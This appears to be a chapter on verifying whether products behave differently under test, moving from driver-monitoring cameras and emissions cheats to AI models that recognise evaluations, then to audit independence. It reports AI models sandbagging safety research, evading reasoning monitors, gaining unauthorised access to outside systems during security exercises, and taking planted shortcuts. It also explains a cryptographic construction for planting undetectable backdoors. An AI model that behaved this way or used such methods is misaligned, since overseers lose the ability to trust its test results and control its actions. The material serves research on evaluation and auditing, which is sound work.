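The same method works for a camera that checks whether a driver is watching the road. The tester could start with one of Euro NCAP's spot checks, in which a test driver looks at the road for four seconds and then at the glovebox, and measure the number of seconds until the warning. The tester then changes details that shouldn't matter and checks that the time stays about the same.

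| What the tester varies | Should leave the result unchanged | May rightly change it |
|---|---|---|
| Face | A different driver within the range the maker claims to cover, a new haircut, ordinary glasses | Very dark glasses, which the car should report |
| Light | Cloud instead of sun, a street lamp passing overhead | Sun shining straight into the lens |
| Seat | 5 cm further back, a slight slouch | A posture that hides the face from the camera |
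| Route | A public road instead of a test track, a gentle bend | A drop below 50 km/h, where the EU rule allows 6 seconds instead of 3.5 |
| Sequence | Looking away after nine seconds instead of four, no restart before the test | A second glance soon after the first, if the system adds glances up |

The right-hand column matters because a rule with a sharp boundary can legitimately produce a large difference. A car that warns after 3.5 seconds at 52 km/h and after 6 seconds at 48 km/h is following the EU rule. The tester should either keep all variations on one side of the boundary or compare each result with what the rule requires at that speed.

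Robust cleanness also needs an adjustment here, because the absolute difference that Biewer and colleagues used for the Nissan counts any large change as a failure, including a fall in emissions. A camera that warned sooner on the road than on the test track would also fail, although this would make nobody less safe. A verifier concerned only with leniency would count only warnings that come later than in the official test. The tester should also repeat the official test several times before setting κo, to see how much the warning time varies when nothing has changed.

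Suppose the warning comes after 3.6 seconds on the test track and 3.7 seconds with the seat further back, but after 6.9 seconds on a public road at the same speed. With κo = 0.5 seconds, the camera fails. The cause might be the vibration, the changing light or a line of code that checks the car's location. The tester can check for the last of these by returning to the track and feeding the car false satellite coordinates that place it on the public road. If the warning now takes 6.9 seconds, the system depends on location. If it still takes 3.6, the tester can rule out the satellite signal and vary the light next.

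Faces are harder to compare than speeds because there is no agreed measure of how different two faces are. The 2023 paper describes the same problem for a hypothetical system that scores university applicants and should give similar people similar scores. It concludes that distances between people are harder to define than distances between drives, and that how to obtain them is still a research question. For a camera, a list of allowed changes like the one in the table may work better than a formula.

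If each of six details has three settings, there are 729 combinations, and testing them all at five minutes each would take about 61 hours. Testing 30 random combinations takes two and a half hours and has a 96% chance of exposing a camera that misbehaves in a tenth of all 729.

### Reading the firmware

Reading the code can show what a product would do in conditions that nobody has tried. For instance, the code of the cheating toy controller has a line that checks whether the throttle value is one used in the test.

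A real engine computer holds far more code, and outsiders usually have only the firmware, the machine instructions stored in the device. Contag and colleagues therefore wrote a program that analyses firmware without running it, a technique called static analysis. It looked for the stored distance curves and the flag they had found in Volkswagen's software. They ran it on about 900 firmware versions, more than any laboratory could test on the road, which let them trace the detector across hundreds of versions.

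The firmware showed the mechanism behind the pollution, which the road tests had left open, but only the road tests measured how much came out of the exhaust. This kind of static analysis also finds only the patterns it was written to look for, so a program that searches for distance curves will miss Fiat's timer until somebody adds timers to the search.

### What a proof can cover

A proof covers every input, which neither testing nor pattern search does. The proof for the honest toy controller takes one line. The outputs for throttle values x and x′ are x/2 and x′/2, which differ by |x − x′|/2, so inputs at most 2 apart always give outputs at most 1 apart. The same argument fails for the cheating controller, and the point where it fails shows where the problem is.

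Robust cleanness is harder to prove than most software properties because it compares two runs of a program instead of describing one. D'Argenio and colleagues handle this with self-composition. They join two copies of the program into one, give the copies inputs that are close together, and prove that the outputs stay close. This lets them use standard tools for checking a single program. Their case studies were small and simple, intended to show that the approach is feasible.

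Such proofs have taken too much work to be practical for most products. Verifying seL4, a small operating system kernel, took about 20 person-years. If AI models that write machine-checkable proofs reduce that work enough, a regulator could reasonably ask a carmaker for such a proof.

A proof covers only the property it states, so it matters which property is proved. Volkswagen's engine software could have been proved never to crash and still have weakened the pollution controls on the road. For driver monitoring, a useful property would be that two runs differing only in the satellite signal give the same warnings. Proving this would rule out using the satellite signal to recognise a test track, but the system could still recognise the track from the scenery that the cabin camera captures through the rear window.

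A proof also can't show that the driver is watching the road, because the software has only numbers from a camera. It could establish that the car always warns when the attention score stays below 50 for 3.5 seconds, but the proof would still be correct for a car that gives a doll's head a score of 95. Proving that the score hardly changes when each pixel changes slightly wouldn't rule this out, because a picture of a doll's head differs from a picture of a driver by much more than that.

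The classifier that computes the score is also hard to check by reading code, the method that exposed Volkswagen. An engineer can find an instruction that compares distance with a stored curve, but a dependence on test conditions that a model learned in training is spread over millions of weights, and no single line of code contains it.

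## AI models that can tell they are being tested

A model can learn to separate test conditions from ordinary use without anyone intending it, because training rewards whatever regularity helps the model reproduce the labels. Suppose a carmaker needs recordings of drivers reading their phones. Asking people to do this in traffic would be dangerous, so the company stages most of these clips on a test track, while most of its clips of attentive drivers come from public roads. The numbers are invented:

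| | Test track | Public road |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 inattentive clips | 1,800 | 200 |
| 8,000 attentive clips | 800 | 7,200 |

The scenery now predicts the label, because the track accounts for 90% of the inattentive clips and 10% of the attentive ones. A classifier that uses the scenery will multiply the odds of inattention by nine on the track and divide them by nine on the road. If the odds start at 1 to 4 and a downward glance by itself triples them, they become 6.75 to 1 on the track, a probability of 87%, and 1 to 12 on the road, or 8%. A car that warns above 50% would warn about this glance on the track but not on the road.

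If the company had filmed both kinds of clip in the same places, the probability would be 43% everywhere. The car would miss the glance on the track too and so fail the test, as it should.

This camera has learned to link scenery with labels and has no concept of a test. A general-purpose language model can do more because its training text includes writing about AI tests. It can write in its reasoning that a situation looks like a test, guess what the test measures, and act on the guess.

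### Awareness, sandbagging and overfitting

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. The term does not imply that the model is conscious. A model has this ability if its answers, reasoning or internal signals distinguish tests from real use better than chance. "Belief" here means whatever in the model marks a situation as a test.

*A Framework for Eval Awareness*, a post on the forum LessWrong, separates whether a model believes it is being tested from whether it behaves the same way in the test as in real use. A model may recognise a test and still behave as it always does, in which case the result is valid. It may also mistake a test for real use but behave differently after release, because the test imitated a different job from the one it was released to do. In the post's example, a model is tested realistically on designing a company's security infrastructure,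 but the company later uses it in a different security role.

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance, for example to appear less capable of something dangerous. A model can sandbag because it recognizes a test, but it can also do so on tasks it takes to be real. OpenAI's researchers noticed that GPT-6 Astra added needless prerequisites to safety research tasks and abandoned solutions that worked. They then gave it the same coding tasks described as either safety research or capabilities research. According to the blogger thezvi, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, it completed about 10% of the hidden grading items under the safety description and about 16% under the capabilities description.

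That gap is real underperformance, but it is sandbagging only if it is deliberate. In most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly. Marcus Williams of OpenAI said there was no evidence of strategy and offered the simpler explanation that the model treats such tasks as dubious without openly refusing them.

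Training can often undo sandbagging. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to do badly unless the prompt contained a password. They found that further training on a few good demonstrations was often enough to restore the models' full ability without the password. This method works only if the verifier has good demonstrations and permission to train the model.

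Overfitting to a benchmark usually errs in the other direction. The model scores too well because its training included the test's questions or close variants of them, and it needn't recognise the test. New questions expose this, because an overfitted model should do worse on them. When OpenAI measured how well GPT-6 Astra could exploit software flaws, it worried that the model had already seen old flaws in training, so it built an extra benchmark from June to August 2026. A model that recognises tests may do equally well on new questions, since questions in the same format still look like a test.

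### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest way to find out whether a model can recognize a test is to ask it. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, showed models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets and asked them to judge which came from tests and which from real use. They scored the answers by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript is rated more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.83, and a simple human baseline reached 0.92. Because the prompt itself raises the question, the score shows how well a model can distinguish tests from real use, not how often it considers the matter unprompted.

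To learn whether models can tell they are being tested, researchers read what the models write while they work. In Anthropic's 2025 tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 called out the testers or refused to answer about 13% of the time, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), a talk by Hobbhahn, the head of the testing group Apollo Research, reports a rise in evaluation awareness from 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% in experimental models trained with more reinforcement learning.

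The newest figures are much higher. OpenAI compared six of its models in a safety test and in similar real sessions. The models mentioned in their reasoning that they were in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), which covers its latest models, on 17 November. According to the card's summary, reproduced in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better in some tests at evading monitors that read its reasoning.

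The figures of 1%, 13% and 80% do not establish a trend, because they come from different tests with different definitions of a positive result. A grading rubric published with *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' values affect their answers, counts hedged remarks such as "this might be a test" and comments about a "sandbox". A rubric that required a confident statement would count far fewer cases in the same transcripts. OpenAI also tracks a broader category, metagaming, which it defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario. A model that reasons about how a grader will score its answer is metagaming, and it may do so in real use as well as in tests.

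Reading a model's reasoning also misses whatever the model doesn't write down. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found almost no written mentions of testing in most of the open-weight models it surveyed. Researchers therefore also examine internal signals, often with a probe, a small classifier trained to read one property from a model's activations (the numbers that pass between its layers). *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on six models to separate test prompts from deployment prompts, and for every model the probe at the best layer reached an AUC above 0.7. *Section 4a*, a summary of Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that in about 29% of audit transcripts, internal signals indicated that the model privately considered it might be in a test.

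### Recognising a test can make behaviour better or worse

One would expect a model to behave better when it recognises a test, as Volkswagen's cars did, and Sonnet 4.5 fits this pattern. Anthropic found internal features (patterns of activation that correspond to concepts) for ideas such as "fake or suspicious content", and these grew stronger over training. When researchers suppressed them, the model mentioned tests much less often and in some cases misbehaved more. It still did at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. Anthropic suspects a fairly harmless mechanism, in which recognising a test makes the model pay more attention to ethical principles. Transformer also reports that the company could not rule out that awareness had lowered the deception rates it measured.

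Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how AI agents respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle in the middle of a long task. All six OpenAI models respected warnings 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points less often in the test than in comparable real sessions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

The researchers' explanation is that the models guessed wrongly what the test was for. In some runs the model correctly inferred that it measured respect for warnings, and 61.3% of those runs succeeded. In others the model inferred that it measured resistance to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. A model that suspects prompt injection has a reason to ignore a warning, and only 22.8% of those runs succeeded, compared with 46.1% overall. Runs were not randomly assigned to these groups,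 so the researchers also ran an experiment. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct or the incorrect purpose moved its score substantially in opposite directions.

*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found the same kind of split in another company's model, Qwen3-32B, on requests that a cautious model should refuse. The model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated the request as a test of ability than when its reasoning treated the request as a test of safety.

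A verifier therefore can't correct for test awareness by lowering every score, since the true rate may be higher or lower than the measured one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that scored better in the test also tended to do better in production, so the test could still rank models, though a sample of only six is weak evidence.

A single good result can be hard to interpret. OpenAI planted a second solution in the software surrounding some hacking exercises that a model could take instead of solving the problem. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to take it in most runs, and GPT-6 Astra never did. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a critical post on LessWrong, objects that Astra's reasoning mentioned how it would be graded in at least half of the runs, so the model may have spotted the trap. The result would be the same whether Astra spotted the trap or had no tendency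 to cheat. OpenAI later added a note to its system card that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, wrote in its review of GPT-5.6 Sol that it could become more concerned if future models displayed far fewer undesirable tendencies, because they might have learned to evade detection. It says a traditional test before release cannot settle whether they have, and that doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

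### Mistaking the real world for a test

A model can also mistake real surroundings for a test. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet during security exercises and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. By September the company had disclosed a fourth incident. The models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

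The false instruction came from the testers, so the incidents don't show how often a model would make this mistake unprompted. The OpenAI figures suggest it could happen often. Suppose a model's reasoning mentions a test in 70% of tests and 10% of real sessions, both within the published ranges, and that one session in 100 is a test. Out of 10,000 sessions, 70 of the 100 tests and 990 of the 9,900 real sessions would prompt a mention. When this model writes that it is probably in a test, it would be wrong more than nine times out of ten.

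For an interlock, this error can be worse than test-specific good behaviour. An AI agent that should ask before paying a bill might pay without asking because the invoice looks made up, and the payment would be real. A verifier can check for this by running sessions that look artificial but still require the agent to ask. The agent passes if it asks, whether or not its reasoning mentions a test.

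### Backdoors that tests cannot find

The dependence described so far arises by accident, and a search has a fair chance of finding it. A dependence planted on purpose can be much harder to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that whoever trains a classifier can hide a backdoor in it that no efficient test can find. The backdoor is a secret way to change the classifier's answer to any input by altering that input slightly.

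Their first construction works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. A signature scheme has a secret key that produces signatures and a public key that checks them. The construction works like this:

1. The dishonest maker trains an ordinary classifier and keeps the secret key.
2. It adds a component containing the public key, which reads fine details of each input as a message with a signature attached.
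3. If the signature is invalid, as it is for practically every input in the world, the classifier gives its ordinary answer.
4. If it is valid, the classifier gives the opposite answer.

A tester without the secret key would have to forge a signature to find an input on which the backdoored classifier differs from the ordinary one. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can forge one. Signature schemes with this property exist if one-way functions (easy to compute but hard to reverse) exist. If the assumption holds, a tester will not find a difference even by querying both versions as often as time allows, so neither an adversarial search nor a robust cleanness test would help.

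A tester who can read the model might notice the signature check, so the researchers give a second construction that survives inspection. The maker runs a standard training algorithm as described and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. Even someone with all the weights and the training data cannot tell the result from an untampered model. The guarantee depends on stronger and more specific assumptions, and the proofs cover only certain simple models. For models trained with random Fourier features, the assumption is that a noisy-equations problem related to lattice cryptography is hard. For networks with one layer of random ReLU units, it is that finding a sparse pattern hidden in random data is hard. Checking that the maker followed the algorithm would not reveal the tampering, so the verifier would have to supply the random numbers.

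*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues, 2024) extends undetectable backdoors to neural networks in general. The construction requires the maker to release the network in a cryptographically scrambled form. A regulator could refuse to approve scrambled models, which seems a reasonable rule for a safety interlock in any case.

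These theorems apply to a driver-monitoring classifier at least as directly as to a chat model, but they limit testing less than they seem to. The backdoor is no use for Volkswagen's kind of cheat, because a valid signature almost never occurs by chance and the camera would behave properly for every ordinary driver. If a camera is lenient on one trip in ten, the leniency doesn't depend on a secret key, and random tests will find it. A maker could use the backdoor to sell a way past the interlock to chosen customers, such as a haulage firm that wants to silence the alerts in its lorries. But the signature must reach the classifier exactly, and noise from the lens and sensor would probably destroy fine details in a picture held in front of the camera, so the customer would need an adapter on the data line behind it.

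### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A verifier who can't detect a backdoor may still be able to neutralise it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to do this without asking the model about the input that the attacker chose. Suppose the correct answer is three times the input, and the attacker has arranged for the model to answer 99 when the input is 5. The user picks a random number, say 7, and asks for the answers at 12 (5 + 7) and at 7. The model gives 36 and 21, and the difference is 15, which is the correct answer for 5. The attacker can't prepare for this because the user chose the number at random.

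If the model is wrong on 1% of random inputs, each such calculation is wrong at most 2% of the time. The user can do the calculation three times and take the middle answer, which will be wrong at most about once in 800 times.

The trick works only if the correct answer has a known mathematical structure. The paper covers linear functions, polynomials and functions whose Fourier transform has a few large terms. The function that maps a cabin camera's pixels to whether the driver is watching the road isn't known to be any of these, so the guarantee doesn't carry over to it. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues had already considered a cruder defence, which averages the model's answers over several noisy copies of the input. This can neutralise a backdoor that relies on input changes that are small compared with the noise, but a dishonest maker can design one that uses larger changes.

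### Tests built from real use

Developers build tests from ordinary sessions to make the tests harder to recognise. OpenAI's *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* takes real conversations stripped of identifying details, keeps the opening of each and has the new model continue from there. Simulating a session is harder for agents, which act on files and other software, so OpenAI uses a separate language model to simulate the tools' responses, based on a snapshot of the code and the tool calls recorded in the original session.

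The main weakness is those simulated responses. OpenAI says that inconsistencies in them can reveal that the environment is artificial, and that environments that seemed realistic to one generation of models may be easy for the next to identify. Old sessions also come from people using an earlier product, so they can't include tricks that operators will invent for the new one.

*Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that models' awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible, not on how realistic the scenario looked. If this holds, someone testing an agent's payment confirmations would do better to give the agent a believable reason to pay the bill than to make the invoice look more realistic. The result comes from open-weight models in one family of scenarios, so it may not hold for the strongest models.

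A camera classifier is much easier to test this way. The verifier can record drivers on ordinary trips, with their consent, and feed the footage to the software. The verifier doesn't need to simulate anything until the tested version first gives a warning that the recorded car did not, because a warning changes what the driver does next.

### Matching test cases with real ones

The comparison by Hsu and Arnesen is currently the best direct check on whether a test predicts real behaviour. According to Infobae, the researchers concede that their matching was approximate and that six models is a small sample. If the warnings in the test were more ambiguous than those in real sessions, some of the gap would come from that added difficulty rather than from the models' awareness of being tested.

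The method also applies to cameras, and it doesn't require assuming that the software has beliefs. A verifier would match glances recorded on the test track with glances recorded on the road by length, direction and light, and have people label both from the video. The smaller the difference in detection rates, the more glances the verifier needs to compare. If the camera detects 90% of glances on the track and 80% on the road, about 200 of each give a four-in-five chance of finding a statistically significant difference. If the rates are 98% and 96%, it takes about 1,100 of each.

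Matching also requires data from real use, so a verifier can't do it for a product that nobody has driven yet. The verifier can use data from the previous model or a supervised trial fleet instead, but this assumes that the new product behaves like them.

### Reading the signals and changing the cues

Probes need no sample of real use of the finished product, but they need access to the model's internals. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* that probes on Llama 3.3 70B could separate real test prompts from deployment prompts. The probes also correctly classified existing safety tests as tests, suggesting that the model internally represents those tests as artificial.

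An AUC of 0.7 still leaves three pairs in ten in the wrong order, which is too weak to certify a single session. A probe may also be responding to something other than a belief about testing. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (Singh and Chaudhary, 2026) found that smaller models relied on the format of the prompt, while larger ones often relied on higher-order reasoning. If test prompts are mostly multiple-choice, a probe that detects multiple-choice formatting will score well. And a model may represent a distinction without using it. The carmaker's camera could encode "test track" in its internal signals without this affecting whether it warns.

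To find out whether the signal affects behaviour, the verifier has to change it and see if the behaviour changes. Singh and Chaudhary did this with 200 prompts that had triggered strong awareness of testing in six compact models. They rewrote the prompts to remove cues of testing and shifted the models' internal signals away from the pattern associated with tests. Together, the two methods changed the behaviour in 70.58% of cases on average, more than either did alone. This is good evidence that the cues affected behaviour on these prompts, but the average effect on ordinary tests is probably smaller because the researchers selected prompts that triggered high awareness.

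Verifiers can also add cues that the model is being tested. Hobbhahn reports that covert harmful behaviour increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested and decreased when they added it. But the result depends heavily on the cue. A verifier who only added the sentence "this is an evaluation" to OpenAI's test would have seen no significant change and might have concluded that the score was sound.

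Another weakness of shifting internal signals is that researchers seldom know everything a signal represents. Suppressing the signal for "fake or suspicious content" in a chat model might also make the model less suspicious of a fraudster, so its behaviour would get worse for a reason unrelated to tests. Researchers can also shift the signals by the same amount in random directions to see how much any disturbance of that size changes the behaviour. Even with a clear result, they can't be sure that the altered model behaves as the ordinary one would in use.

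If the system uses a camera, the verifier can edit the picture instead of the signals and know exactly what has changed. In the carmaker's example, the verifier takes the track recording of a downward glance and replaces the view through the rear window with a public road. The eyes, the face and the timing stay the same, but the system's estimated probability of inattention falls from 87% to 8%.

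## Who verifies, with what access and at whose expense

To swap the view through the rear window in a car's cabin-camera recordings, a verifier needs the raw recordings and a way to run the maker's software on the edited ones. The maker doesn't have to provide either unless a law requires it. How much a verifier can find out therefore depends on its terms with the maker as well as its skill.

### The parts of independence

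Whether a verifier is independent comes down to five questions:

- Who chooses the tester? If the maker does, testers known for failing products lose work.
- Who pays, and can the result affect the pay?
- What may the tester see? A laboratory that gets only a finished car can't look for a line of code that checks the car's location.
- Who can stop, delay or cut the report?
- Who can recheck the tester? If nobody ever repeats a measurement, a tester can invent it.

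Testers often have either financial independence from the manufacturer or detailed access to its product, but not both. Insurers fund IIHS, which chooses which cars to rate and publishes its findings but learns little about the cars' code. A technical service assessing the EU's drowsiness warning reads the manufacturer's whole dossier, but the manufacturer hires it.

A third party is somebody other than the maker and the buyer, and a third party can fail on all five points. Even an independent verifier may lack competence. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and researchers from METR and another nonprofit investigated. METR takes no money from AI companies. Yet Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that one of the researchers, Ryan Greenblatt, conceded afterwards that the field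 lacks good ways to understand what many agents are doing together. The team had so much material that it delegated much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement it trusted less than its own. Volkswagen's engineers were not independent, but they knew better than any outsider how the cars behaved on the road.

### An experiment with auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that these terms matter comes from audits of factory pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm. The plant chose the firm and paid it. On paper the auditors were competent, as each team had four members with relevant degrees and needed recertification every two years. A firm could lose its licence for filing false reports, and it could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row.

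Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Auditors could hardly have taken all the required readings for the reported fee.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement together with the state's pollution regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. A lottery put 233 of them under new rules for two years, and the other 240 carried on as before. The new rules had four parts:

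1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
3. Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning the plant, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

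Near the end, the researchers also had the colleges back-check plants under the old rules, which showed how far ordinary audits were from the truth. The clearest case is particulate matter, the dust and soot from boilers:

| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the legal limit | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| In the auditors' reports | 73% | 39% |
| In the back-checks | 19% | 14% |

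Under the old rules, auditors reported that 93% of plants met the particulate limit, but 59% of back-check readings exceeded it. Readings just below the limit were convenient because they showed compliance without looking suspiciously low.

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old rules falsely showed compliance. The new rules cut that by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants where the new rules applied, so more honest auditors signing up for the new rules can't alone explain the drop.

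About six months after the last audits, a separate survey measured emissions at 408 plants. Plants under the new rules polluted 0.21 standard deviations less on average, and the dirtiest ones improved the most. Those plants faced the greatest risk from accurate reports, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as cutting off electricity, for large violations.

The experiment can't show which of the four changes produced the effect, because every plant under the new rules got all four. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on one another. Higher pay alone would leave room for side payments, and back-checks alone would do little if plants could still hire auditors known for leniency. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They also warn that the results may not carry over to other sectors or countries.

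Auditors arranged their visits in advance under both the old and the reformed rules, so a plant could still game an audit by switching on its filters for the day. Some of the gap between audits and back-checks may come from plants that did this, but that would hardly explain why three quarters of readings fell in a narrow band below the limit.

If the Gujarat rules were applied to driver monitoring, a regulator would choose the laboratory by lot, charge carmakers a levy to pay the laboratory, and have a second laboratory repeat one test in five on cars bought from dealers. No major approval system works this way.

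### Who approves a product before sale

In the United States, a carmaker certifies for itself that its cars meet the federal safety standards. NHTSA does not approve them before sale, but it buys and tests some afterwards, investigates defects and can order a recall. The carmaker has no outside laboratory to influence, but the first independent check may come only after the cars are on the road. If no standard covers a function, the maker has nothing to certify, and the agency has to prove afterwards that the product has a defect posing an unreasonable risk. For emissions, by contrast, a model needs a certificate from EPA before it can go on sale, which is why the agency could put so much pressure on Volkswagen by withholding one.

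The EU requires approval before sale for safety as well. A carmaker applies to one country's approval authority, and a testing firm that the authority has designated, called a technical service, carries out or witnesses the tests. The approval is valid throughout the EU. Because the carmaker can choose the country and pays for the tests, it has much the same influence as a plant in Gujarat had under the old rules.

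At the time of the diesel scandal, an EU country could do little about a car that another had wrongly approved. In 2016, Germany's vehicle authority concluded that some Fiat diesels contained defeat devices. Italy, which had approved the cars, disagreed. Germany couldn't withdraw Italy's approval, so it had to ask the European Commission to mediate.

Regulation 2018/858, which has applied since September 2020, mainly changed who can recheck a car, and the maker still chooses the approval authority. The Commission can now test cars itself, order recalls across the EU and fine a maker up to €30,000 per vehicle. Each EU country must check at least one vehicle for every 40,000 newly registered there the year before. For 10 million new vehicles a year, that is only 250 required checks, spread over every rule a vehicle has to meet. Few of them, if any, are likely to involve holding a photograph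 in front of a cabin camera.

For machines, the EU mostly relies on the maker's own declaration that the product conforms. Some products must instead be assessed by a notified body, a testing organisation that a government has designated and that the maker chooses and pays. The Machinery Regulation requires this for safety components whose behaviour is "fully or partially self-evolving" through machine learning. A camera that stops a press when it recognises a hand might be one of these components. But its maker could argue that a model frozen before sale doesn't evolve, and so keep the assessment in-house.

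The AI Act is the first of these laws to explicitly cover the manipulation of a model. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to maintain it throughout their life. Where appropriate, the maker must take measures against poisoned training data, poisoned pre-trained components, and inputs designed to make the model err. A doll's head in front of a camera fits that last description. However, the same paragraph refers to attempts by "unauthorised third parties", and a driver who fools his own car isn't obviously one. A regulator would do better to cover him under the Act's separate duty to assess foreseeable misuse.

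Who checks compliance with Article 15 of the EU AI Act depends on the product. If the AI is a safety component in a product that already needs a notified body, as many medical devices do, the same body checks the AI as part of that assessment. For most other high-risk uses, such as software that ranks job applicants, the provider assesses itself. When a notified body carries out the Act's own procedure, it can demand the training data. It can get the model's parameters only by reasoned request, after other ways of checking have proved insufficient.

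None of this is in force yet for high-risk systems. An amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act itself, such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Even then, Article 15 won't apply directly to a car's driver-monitoring camera. The Act leaves cars to the type-approval rules and only obliges the EU to take the Act's requirements into account when writing new type-approval rules.

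### What the tester may see

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper and colleagues distinguished four levels of access. For a driver-monitoring camera, they look like this:

| Access | What the tester gets | What that adds |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | A car to drive | Tricks that work, and differences between track and road |
| Grey-box | Also some internal values, such as the attention score | Near misses, which speed up the search |
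| White-box | Also the code and weights, with permission to run and change them | Causes, such as a dependence on location |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, design documents, test records, interviews | Reasons, such as inattentive clips filmed mostly on a test track |

A tester with black-box access can prove a product unsafe by finding one trick that works, but can't prove it safe, however many attacks fail. The tester also can't tell why the product behaved as it did, which matters when investigating whether the maker wrote a rule or the model learned it in training.

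If the auditor has to use a company's online service, the company can single out the auditor's account, as Uber did with Portland's officials. *Under Manipulations, Are Some AI Models Harder to Audit?* (Godinot et al., 2024) proves that if a model is flexible enough to fit any data, no strategy for choosing questions beats picking them at random when the auditor estimates certain properties, such as whether two groups get equal treatment. Such a model can answer the auditor's questions perfectly and give any answers at all elsewhere.

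*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) proposes a defence in which the auditor brings its own knowledge of the right answers. Suppose a driver-monitoring service sends too many false alerts for drivers with glasses, and a regulator asks for equal rates. The company could pass by suppressing alerts for these drivers whenever the regulator is testing. But the service would then miss some drivers who were looking away, and a regulator with its own labelled clips would notice the drop in accuracy. The clips have to be private, because the company could recognise clips from a public collection and answer those correctly.

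Even white-box access won't reveal the cryptographic backdoors described earlier, and it helps only if the code and weights the tester receives are the ones in the cars.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, grade audits of leading AI companies on four levels, by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, which they consider the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them. Only at the highest could auditors rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues say that the top two levels aren't yet feasible, technically or organisationally. Some of them work for organisations that would do the auditing, including METR, and so have an interest in more of it, which makes this assessment more credible.

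### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Anthropic acted first, on 15 October. It announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to what its own risk assessment teams have, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The access excludes customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories it defined in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified.

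METR keeps the six evaluators it has at Anthropic apart from its other staff. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what these six see. Anthropic's other evaluators have weaker terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that reviewed a chapter of Anthropic's risk report, needs approval to publish.

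OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations, which it calls embedded assessors. All four may publish, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out the terms:

- Apollo Research has six people at OpenAI for four months. They are checking whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice.
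- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. Within that run, it sets its own priorities.
- Transluce is reviewing the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests for six weeks. It can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
- Goodfire is studying the insides of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

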